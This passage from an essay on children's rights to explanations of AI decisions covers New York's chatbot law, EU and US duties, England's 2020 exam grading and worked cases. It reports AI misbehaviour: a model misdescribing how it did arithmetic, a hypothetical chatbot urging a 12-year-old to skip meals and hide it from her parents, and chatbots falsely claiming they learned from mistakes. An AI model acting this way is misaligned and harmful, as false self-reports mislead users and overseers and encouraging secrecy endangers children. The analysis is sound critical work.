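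The New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) covers any generative AI system that holds a continuing conversation in ordinary language, not just apps sold as companions. It exempts systems that serve only a narrow purpose, such as customer service or technical assistance, and can't respond on other topics. Operators may offer the features it bans for minors only to users they have verified as adults by an approved method. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

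The law lists 12 kinds of unsafe feature. Several concern harmful content, such as encouraging self-harm or secrecy. Others restrict how a chatbot may describe itself to a minor. It may not suggest that it is human, is alive or has human emotions. It also may not claim a personal or professional relationship with the minor, present its output as personal opinions, or deceive the minor about its "mechanical and non-sentient nature".

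These restrictions affect how self-explanations are worded but don't require them to be faithful. Suppose a chatbot tells a pupil, "I gave your essay a 5 because I found the ending disappointing." This suggests a human emotion and reads like a personal opinion. The operator could change it to "The essay received a 5 because the ending does not answer the question," which would probably comply even if the ending had no influence on the mark. Similarly, Claude's claim to have added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 was wrong about its method, but it didn't suggest that Claude was human. One could argue that a false account of a calculation deceives a child about the system's mechanical nature. But the provision seems to be aimed at chatbots that pass for people or claim feelings, and a court would have to read it broadly to cover arithmetic.

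### Whether any law requires reasons for an output

The table shows how these laws apply to situations a child might face. The European entries marked with a date depend on the high-risk rules starting as planned.

| Situation | What the child must be told | Reasons she can demand | What regulators or auditors can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: a program alone decides on a school place | That the decision is automated, and the general logic | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | Any information the data protection authority needs |
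| EU: a teacher sets an important mark with a program's help | That the school uses a high-risk system (December 2027) | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Technical documents and logs (December 2027) |
| EU: a platform recommends a video | The main criteria for recommendations | None for that video | Risk assessments and audits of the largest platforms |
| EU: a platform removes her video | The platform's rules on content | A specific statement of reasons | The statement of reasons, in a public database without personal data |
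| EU: a chatbot helps with homework | That it is AI, unless this is obvious | None for the answer | Depends on the system and its use |
| California: a companion chatbot gives advice | That it is AI, repeated periodically (July 2027) | None for the advice | Risk assessments and audits |
| New York: a companion chatbot gives advice | That it isn't human, at least every three hours | None for the advice | Evidence the Attorney General obtains in an investigation |

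The European explanation duties apply when an institution or company makes a decision about a person that she may want to challenge. A chatbot's answer usually leaves the decision to the child. This distinction makes some sense, since a duty to justify every sentence a chatbot writes would be unworkable, and a pupil can ignore bad homework advice more easily than a failed exam. But it makes less sense when a child treats the chatbot as an authority and acts on what it tells her.

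None of the laws in the table requires a chatbot's operator to ensure that the reasons the chatbot gives unprompted are faithful. General consumer law, which prohibits deceptive commercial practices, might sometimes fill the gap. Levy reports that eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults in breach of such laws. Anyone suing over an inaccurate self-explanation would also have to show that it was misleading in a way the law recognises, and a child who lost marks on her homework might struggle to prove much harm.

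International standards are less tied to formal decisions, but they are harder to enforce. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child binds every UN member except the United States, which has not ratified it. Article 12 gives a child who can form her own views the right to express them in matters that affect her. The committee that monitors the Convention said in 2009 that a decision-maker should tell the child the outcome and explain how it considered her views. This interpretation is influential but not binding, and an explanation of how the child's views were considered gives only part of the reason for her result.

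The UN's joint statement on AI and children's rights (November 2025) and version 3.0 of UNICEF's guidance on AI and children (December 2025) aren't binding either. UNICEF asks governments and companies to provide transparency, explainability and accountability for children, as it did in the earlier version that the school robot researchers applied. The guidance covers AI that children use, such as a homework chatbot, and AI that affects them indirectly. A school could make the guidance's requirements binding on a supplier by writing them into a contract. Without such a contract or a national law, a child who receives no explanation can't go to court on the basis of the guidance.

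## What explanation duties could reasonably require

Lawmakers could extend explanation duties beyond formal decisions to video recommendations and chatbot advice. But these duties would do little for children if no developer could meet them or no child could use the explanations.

### Four tests

A duty to explain seems reasonable if it passes four tests:

1. People can meet it with methods that exist now.
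2. It serves a stated purpose, such as letting a pupil contest her mark.
3. Whoever receives the explanation can use it for that purpose.
4. Its cost is in proportion to what is at stake.

These tests are a proposal and have no legal force. They adapt the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's account of rights in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She says a right must protect a weighty, widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives, and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject. She discusses false and unintelligible explanations as part of the question of burdens. Separate tests make it easier to see which part of a proposed duty fails.

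The first test could reward companies for building complex systems, since a company whose marking program nobody could explain would owe pupils no explanation. The test therefore has to cover the choice of system too. If the program can't give a pupil the reasons she needs, the school can still meet the duty by having a teacher mark her essay.

The second test should count a purpose only if a false explanation would defeat it. Otherwise "increasing trust in the program" would qualify, even though a convincing falsehood might serve that purpose best. Contesting a mark qualifies because a pupil who is given the wrong reason for the mark will dispute the wrong thing.

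The fourth test is easy to abuse because a company can calculate its own expenses, but the pupil's loss usually has no price. England's 2020 exam grading exposes a weakness in the third test.

### England's exam grades in 2020

After the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic, teachers submitted a grade for every pupil in every subject and ranked the pupils. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, designed a statistical model that decided how many of each grade a school would get. It involved no neural network. Leaving out later adjustments, the share of a school's pupils who would get a particular grade was

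*P* = *C* + *r*(*q* − *p*).

Here *C* is the share of pupils who got that grade at the school in recent years, *q* is the share predicted for this year's pupils from their earlier exam results, and *p* is the same prediction for the previous pupils. The factor *r* reflects how many pupils had earlier results on record.

Suppose 10% of a school's pupils used to get an A in history, *q* is 25%, *p* is 20% and *r* is 1. Then 15% of this year's pupils get an A, which is three in a group of 20. A pupil whose teachers ranked her fourth gets a B, even if they thought she deserved an A.

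She could have received an excellent explanation: "Your school was allowed three A grades, and your teachers ranked you fourth." It is short, she can understand it, and it describes the procedure that actually produced her grade. It also gives her a correct counterfactual, that she would have got an A if she had been ranked third.

She could do very little with it. Only her school could appeal, on narrow grounds such as wrong data or a procedural error, and it could not challenge the teachers' ranking. She could not change the school's past results. She could sit an exam in the autumn, but that was too late for most university courses starting that year. Ofqual also maintained that these weren't automated decisions under data protection law, because teachers and exam board staff had taken part.

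Ofqual had consulted on the principles of its grading model in the spring, but it published the full details only on the day A-level pupils got their results, in a report of more than 300 pages. The model had lowered almost 40% of the A-level grades that teachers submitted. Four days later, after protests, Ofqual let pupils keep the teacher's grade if it was higher.

Publication probably helped the protesters, since it let anyone see that a school's past results could hold back a strong pupil. So the explanation helped people attack the policy, but it was of little use for contesting an individual grade. If the model had treated only a few hundred pupils badly, they might have had no remedy.

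Vredenburgh describes a case where a general rule was more useful to individuals. An Australian program spread people's yearly income evenly over every fortnight to find those who had claimed too much in benefits. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits in the other half, when she earned nothing. The program would calculate her income as $1,000 a fortnight throughout and send her a debt notice. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could recognise and correct this mistake because, unlike the English pupil, they could dispute the income figure on which the result depended.

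The third test therefore has to cover more than comprehension. The recipient must also be able to take the explanation to someone with the power to change the result. Vredenburgh makes the same point about state benefits, where people can't use an explanation to overturn a refusal unless there is an appeals process. She adds that an appeals process doesn't help people who can't tell whether they should appeal.

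### True reasons and mechanisms

The most demanding view of what children are owed can be set out like this:

1. A system should make serious decisions about children only if someone can give them the true reasons.
2. The true reasons for a network's output are the internal causes that produced it.
3. Only a mechanistic account identifies those causes.
4. Nobody has a complete mechanistic account of a large network's decision.
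5. So large networks should not make serious decisions about children.

A House of Lords committee came close to this conclusion in 2018. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) quotes the committee's view that nobody should deploy an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless it can generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might mean delaying the use of deep neural networks. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) reaches a similar result by recommending models that people can interpret from the start.

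The second premise is too strong, because a counterfactual about spelling errors can be true whatever happens inside the network. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve clinicians' understanding of a system, make their decisions more accurate and help clinicians justify them. This defence only partly applies to a pupil, because a doctor can compare the explanation with the patient.

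The third premise also has a problem, because finding a mechanistic account wouldn't guarantee finding the true reasons. Several accounts may fit the same network equally well, as they did in the tiny XOR networks.

But the argument is harder to answer when a pupil needs to know that something played no part in her result. Neither a counterfactual about spelling nor a partial mechanistic account can show that her dialect didn't matter. If such an influence would be unlawful and the decision would be hard to reverse, it may be sensible to use a rule simple enough to read, or a human examiner. This conclusion is narrower than a ban on neural networks in every decision about children.

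### Machines and teachers

The human examiner may be no easier to see into. This is the starting point of an argument by Zerilli and colleagues, which Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out as follows:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. So that worry is a mistake.

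Zerilli and colleagues support the first premise by pointing out that people often don't know their real motives and invent reasons afterwards. They quote a researcher who says that a human credit checker is more likely to approve a loan for a well-groomed young applicant than for a dishevelled one. The checker is unlikely to give appearance as the reason.

Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation, but they object to demands for the inner workings of a system. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguishes explaining behaviour by physics, by design, and by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays in on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a home, a list of her brain states would not improve the explanation. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of algorithms should be pitched at a similar level.

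People seem to demand more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers. Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) found this difference in three experiments. According to Emma Young (2022) of the British Psychological Society's digest, the researchers think this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

A different standard can still be justified. Hill rejects the second premise because the hidden processes in human minds are similar from person to person, and we have long experience with them. AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data, so they may discriminate in ways that nobody knows to look for. Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that algorithms should meet a higher standard in some situations.

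Scale and ease of testing are two more reasons. A fault in a widely used program affects every school that buys it, whereas one teacher's prejudice affects only her own pupils. A school can also have a program mark the same essay 40 times, with and without its spelling errors, which wouldn't work with a teacher because she would remember the essay. If a school can easily run such tests on a program, it seems fair to expect them.

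A reason at Mary's level, such as "The essay failed because the argument lacked evidence", suits a pupil, but someone still has to test whether it is faithful.

### Results instead of reasons

Some philosophers would shift the effort from explaining decisions to testing systems. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People want explanations because they want decisions to be accurate, fair and safe.
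2. Researchers can test for accuracy, fairness and safety directly.
3. Direct tests are more reliable than explanations, and a demand for explanations may force people to use less accurate systems.
4. So the law should require tests instead of explanations.

*Explanation and The Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2023) recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, partly because the explanations people want may be impossible to extract. Medicine offers some support for this approach. Doctors had good reason to prescribe aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, because it worked. Conversely, a plausible theory suggested that high doses of beta-carotene would help people at high risk of lung cancer, but a trial found more cancers among those who took it.

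But a single measure of performance can mislead. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, imagine a program that predicts which of 1,000 students will fail a physics exam. Its predictions are correct for 93% of the students, but 50 of the 80 it flags go on to pass, and it misses 20 of the 50 who fail, so a school relying on it would not warn them.

Supporters of testing would welcome this argument for better tests, but a case from medicine is harder for them to answer. A neural network learned to predict deaths from pneumonia and was more accurate than rival models, but it rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Hospitals had been sending those patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care had kept them alive. The predictions were accurate as long as hospitals gave that care, but using them to decide who could go home might have killed people.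 Testing that use directly would have been unethical, so it mattered that someone could find out what the predictions depended on.

Good average results also don't help a pupil whose essay was marked wrongly. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified. They think such cases are too rare to support a general right, and that in other cases an explanation is superfluous, unobtainable or not the best remedy. They may be right about essays, because a second examiner can catch a wrong mark without knowing why the program gave it. A refused loan can't be checked this way, because nobody can tell whether the applicant would have repaid.

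In a 2025 review of the medical debate, Blackman finds the case against unexplained AI convincing for systems that act on their own, but not for all medical AI. This fits the essay example, where a teacher who actually reads the essay provides a check that fully automatic marking lacks.

### Reasons for contesting and planning

Vredenburgh starts from what people need to do in institutions they can't easily leave. Her argument has four steps:

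1. People subject to such institutions have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy": influencing the rules, following them to reach their goals, and challenging mistakes.
2. Opaque decisions threaten this interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than other information does.
4. Institutions can provide suitable explanations at a tolerable cost.

A school fits the first step well, since most children have to attend one and its marks affect their futures. A chatbot fits less well because a child can usually close it, though she may not feel able to.

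To support the third step, Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, an American who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013. Each application involved a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest rating. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh argues that most people with so little evidence wouldn't have known they had grounds to complain, so they need to be told why the employer considered the test relevant.

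Behm's case could also support the conclusion that people need advocates more than explanations. He never received an explanation, and the evidence was enough to start a complaint because he had a lawyer to help him. Vredenburgh wants people to have both, and proposes free experts who would explain decisions and help people challenge them, much as a caseworker can tell a benefits claimant which signature is missing. An expert who sees many cases can also notice patterns that no single applicant could.

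The fourth step depends on keeping explanations general. Vredenburgh would require the main rules, the reasons for them, and information about what usually leads to a good result, but not a detailed account of each decision. She thinks algorithms can be explained with few resources. Given the evidence on faithfulness, this view is too optimistic for large networks, and a pupil who receives a wrong explanation may believe they understand when they don't.

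Vredenburgh anticipates part of this problem. For high-stakes decisions that impose harms or concern something people are entitled to, she would rule out opaque procedures that prevent them from learning how to follow the rules. For decisions that distribute benefits, she would accept more abstract explanations. A failing mark that keeps a pupil from graduating is probably closer to the first kind, and a place on a competitive summer course to the second.

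This position accounts for the purpose of an explanation better than the other three. It still needs performance tests, because explaining a bad program clearly doesn't make its marks fair.

### A machine-marked essay

The tables for the next three cases distinguish law, authors' proposals and inferences. An inference follows from the four tests and the evidence about the methods, but no law in the table requires it.

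Suppose a language model marks an essay that counts towards a pupil's final grade, and she fails.

| Who | What they could receive today | Method | Evidence of faithfulness | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil | The program's role, the marking criteria, and a change that would have led to a pass | Counterfactual search | Repeated marking of both versions | EU law for some decisions; repeated marking is an inference |
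| Teacher | The program's error rate near the pass mark, and how stable this mark is | Comparison with examiners; repeated marking | Results on essays not used in training | EU law will require information on limits; the rest is an inference |
| Regulator | The program's version, its logs, and tests that change names or dialect | Reruns of the archived program | The regulator repeats the tests | EU law on records; the specific tests are an inference |
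| All three | Free expert help | A person who knows the system | Depends on the expert's access | Vredenburgh's proposal |

Repeated marking is necessary because a language model can give the same essay different marks. Suppose the original essay passes in 6 of 20 runs, and a version with two spelling errors corrected passes in 17 of 20. If the corrections made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur in only about one in a thousand such experiments. The school can say with some confidence that the spelling errors affected the program's marks. The pupil also learns that her unchanged essay would have passed about 30% of the time, which is more useful for an appeal.

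Kieser and colleagues argue that AI systems should generally avoid high-impact decisions when they are very uncertain about the individual case. A school could apply this by sending every essay with unstable marks to a teacher. That would cost less than having teachers mark every essay twice, and wouldn't depend on pupils knowing how to complain.

The counterfactual is better for contesting the mark than for learning to write. A pupil told that two more linking words would have been enough may scatter "because" through her next essay. Under Vredenburgh's distinction, people who are planning ahead should hear what generally causes good results. The teacher could explain how to connect an argument, which should improve the essay whoever marks it.

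Nobody can yet give the pupil a complete account of how the network produced her mark, or guarantee that nothing irrelevant influenced it. Tests can only put an upper limit on the size of such an influence. If changing the pupil's name on each of 300 randomly chosen essays left every mark the same, the true rate of changed marks could still be as high as about 1% at the 95% confidence level, or about 500 pupils in 50,000.

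Trade secrets are a weak reason for withholding any of this from the pupil, because a counterfactual or a pass rate reveals little about the program's design. Privacy is a stronger reason for caution. Other pupils' essays would make good comparisons but could identify their writers, so the school should use invented essays or totals for large groups.

### A recommended video

A 14-year-old watches several videos about dieting, and a platform then recommends one about extreme fasting. She wants to know why.

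| Who | What they could receive today | Method | Evidence of faithfulness | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | The main criteria for recommendations | A general description by the platform | An audit, if the platform is large enough | EU law |
| Child | The part of her history that led to this video | Rerunning the ranking without that part | The video falls in the ranking | Inference |
| Parent | The settings, and general information about risks | Parental tools | A check that the settings change the feed | Inference |
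| Regulator | How often children see harmful sequences of videos | Test accounts and the platform's own experiments | Repeated tests with different accounts | EU law on risk assessment and audits; the test accounts are an inference |

For the second row, the platform would have to keep the model version and the list of candidate videos. If removing her dieting videos from the history moves the fasting video from first place to eightieth, then "We showed you this because of the dieting videos you watched" is a well-supported explanation. The platform should remove related videos together, since any one of them might have been enough to put the fasting video first.

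Explaining every video would cost too much. If 45 million users each saw 200 videos a day, the platform would have to produce nine billion explanations daily, and almost nobody would read them. If it had to explain videos only on request and one user in a thousand asked about one a day, it would need 45,000. It seems reasonable to require large platforms to explain videos on request, at least in categories known to harm children. Each explanation should include a button that removes the relevant history, since otherwise the child would learn why she saw a video but couldn't prevent similar recommendations.

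Parents may want the same explanation, but it could reveal that a teenager has been watching videos about her sexuality or an illness. Giving parents a general account of the risks and settings protects her privacy better. An older child should usually decide whether to share more. The platform also has to avoid explanations such as "your friend watched this", which disclose somebody else's behaviour.

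Individual explanations are a poor way to control a feed that affects millions of people. According to MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that the public must be able to know about and challenge governing power. If ranking what children see counts as power of that kind, regulators need evidence about the whole system. With enough test accounts, a regulator can discover patterns that one child can't, such as three dieting videos typically leading to thirty more.

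The regulator still couldn't get a full explanation of why the network predicted that this girl would watch this video. It also couldn't tell from the ranking alone whether the video harmed her, because that would take evidence about her life outside the platform.

Children seem to care more about explanations than policymakers do. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (Charisi, Chaudron and colleagues, 2022) describes workshops that the European Commission's research centre held with young people, researchers and policymakers. Transparency and explainability seemed important to the young people and the researchers, but the policymakers gave them the lowest priority. The young participants came from a panel on internet safety, so they may have been more interested in these issues than most young people.

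### A chatbot's harmful reply to a 12-year-old

A 12-year-old tells a chatbot that she wants to lose weight before a school trip. It encourages her to skip meals and hide this from her parents.

She needs help first. An adult or the service itself should tell her plainly that the advice was wrong and dangerous, and put her in touch with someone who can talk to her. The chatbot's own account of why it gave the advice should not serve as the explanation, because such accounts can be convincing but wrong.

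| Who | What they could receive today | Method | Evidence of faithfulness | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | A correction, a route to help, and a simple account of what failed, if known | A person reviews the conversation | The operator's investigation | Inference |
| Parent | What went wrong in the service, and access to personal data the operator holds about her | A report on the safeguards; a data request | Logs, and replays of the conversation | US federal law on access for covered services; the report is an inference |
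| Regulator | The conversation, the model's version and instructions, and how often the reply recurs | Repeated replays with one condition changed | The regulator repeats them | California will require some records and audits; the replays are an inference |

Much of what can be explained concerns the service around the network. Suppose investigators replay the conversation 1,000 times up to the harmful reply, and the chatbot gives similar advice in 30 replays. They then add the child's age to the hidden instructions and repeat the replays, and the chatbot gives such advice only once. If the operator knew her age but its software didn't pass that information to the model, investigators have found a specific fault that the company can fix. They could test the safety filter and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations in the same way.

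Replays require an exact record. If the company has replaced the model or lost the instructions, the new results may be weak evidence about the original reply. An explanation duty for chatbots would therefore depend on a duty to keep records, at least after someone reports serious harm.

Keeping records reduces privacy, especially when a child has told a chatbot things she hasn't told anyone else. In *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children*, Addae, Rogachova and colleagues (2026) explain that the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires the services it covers to let parents review and delete the personal data of children under 13. They note that the Act gives no explicit right to challenge automated decisions. A parent who deletes the conversation in alarm may destroy the best evidence of what happened. It would be sensible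 for the service to warn the parent of this and offer to seal a copy for the regulator. The service should also consider the child's safety before showing a parent everything, since some children talk to chatbots about abuse at home.

Developers with access to the weights could look for features that represent the user as a child and, if they found any, test whether strengthening them makes the chatbot refuse. A positive result would show that the network could represent her age without that representation affecting the advice enough. This result would be worth giving to a regulator, along with the failed experiments and the results for random features. It wouldn't explain the whole reply, which no mechanistic account can yet do.

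A duty to fully explain every harmful reply would therefore fail the first test. A duty to preserve the evidence, replay the conversation and report the results would pass it, and the burden seems proportionate after serious harm. Companies could reasonably withhold details that would help people get around the safety filter, as long as the regulator saw them.

The greatest danger in the operator's answer to the family is false reassurance. A chatbot may write that it has learned from its mistake, but a conversation doesn't normally change the model's weights. If the operator announces a fix, the parent should ask how it was tested. Even if the harmful advice never appeared in 3,000 new replays of the conversation, the true rate could be as high as about one in a thousand. That figure would also apply only to this conversation, and other children will phrase the question differently.
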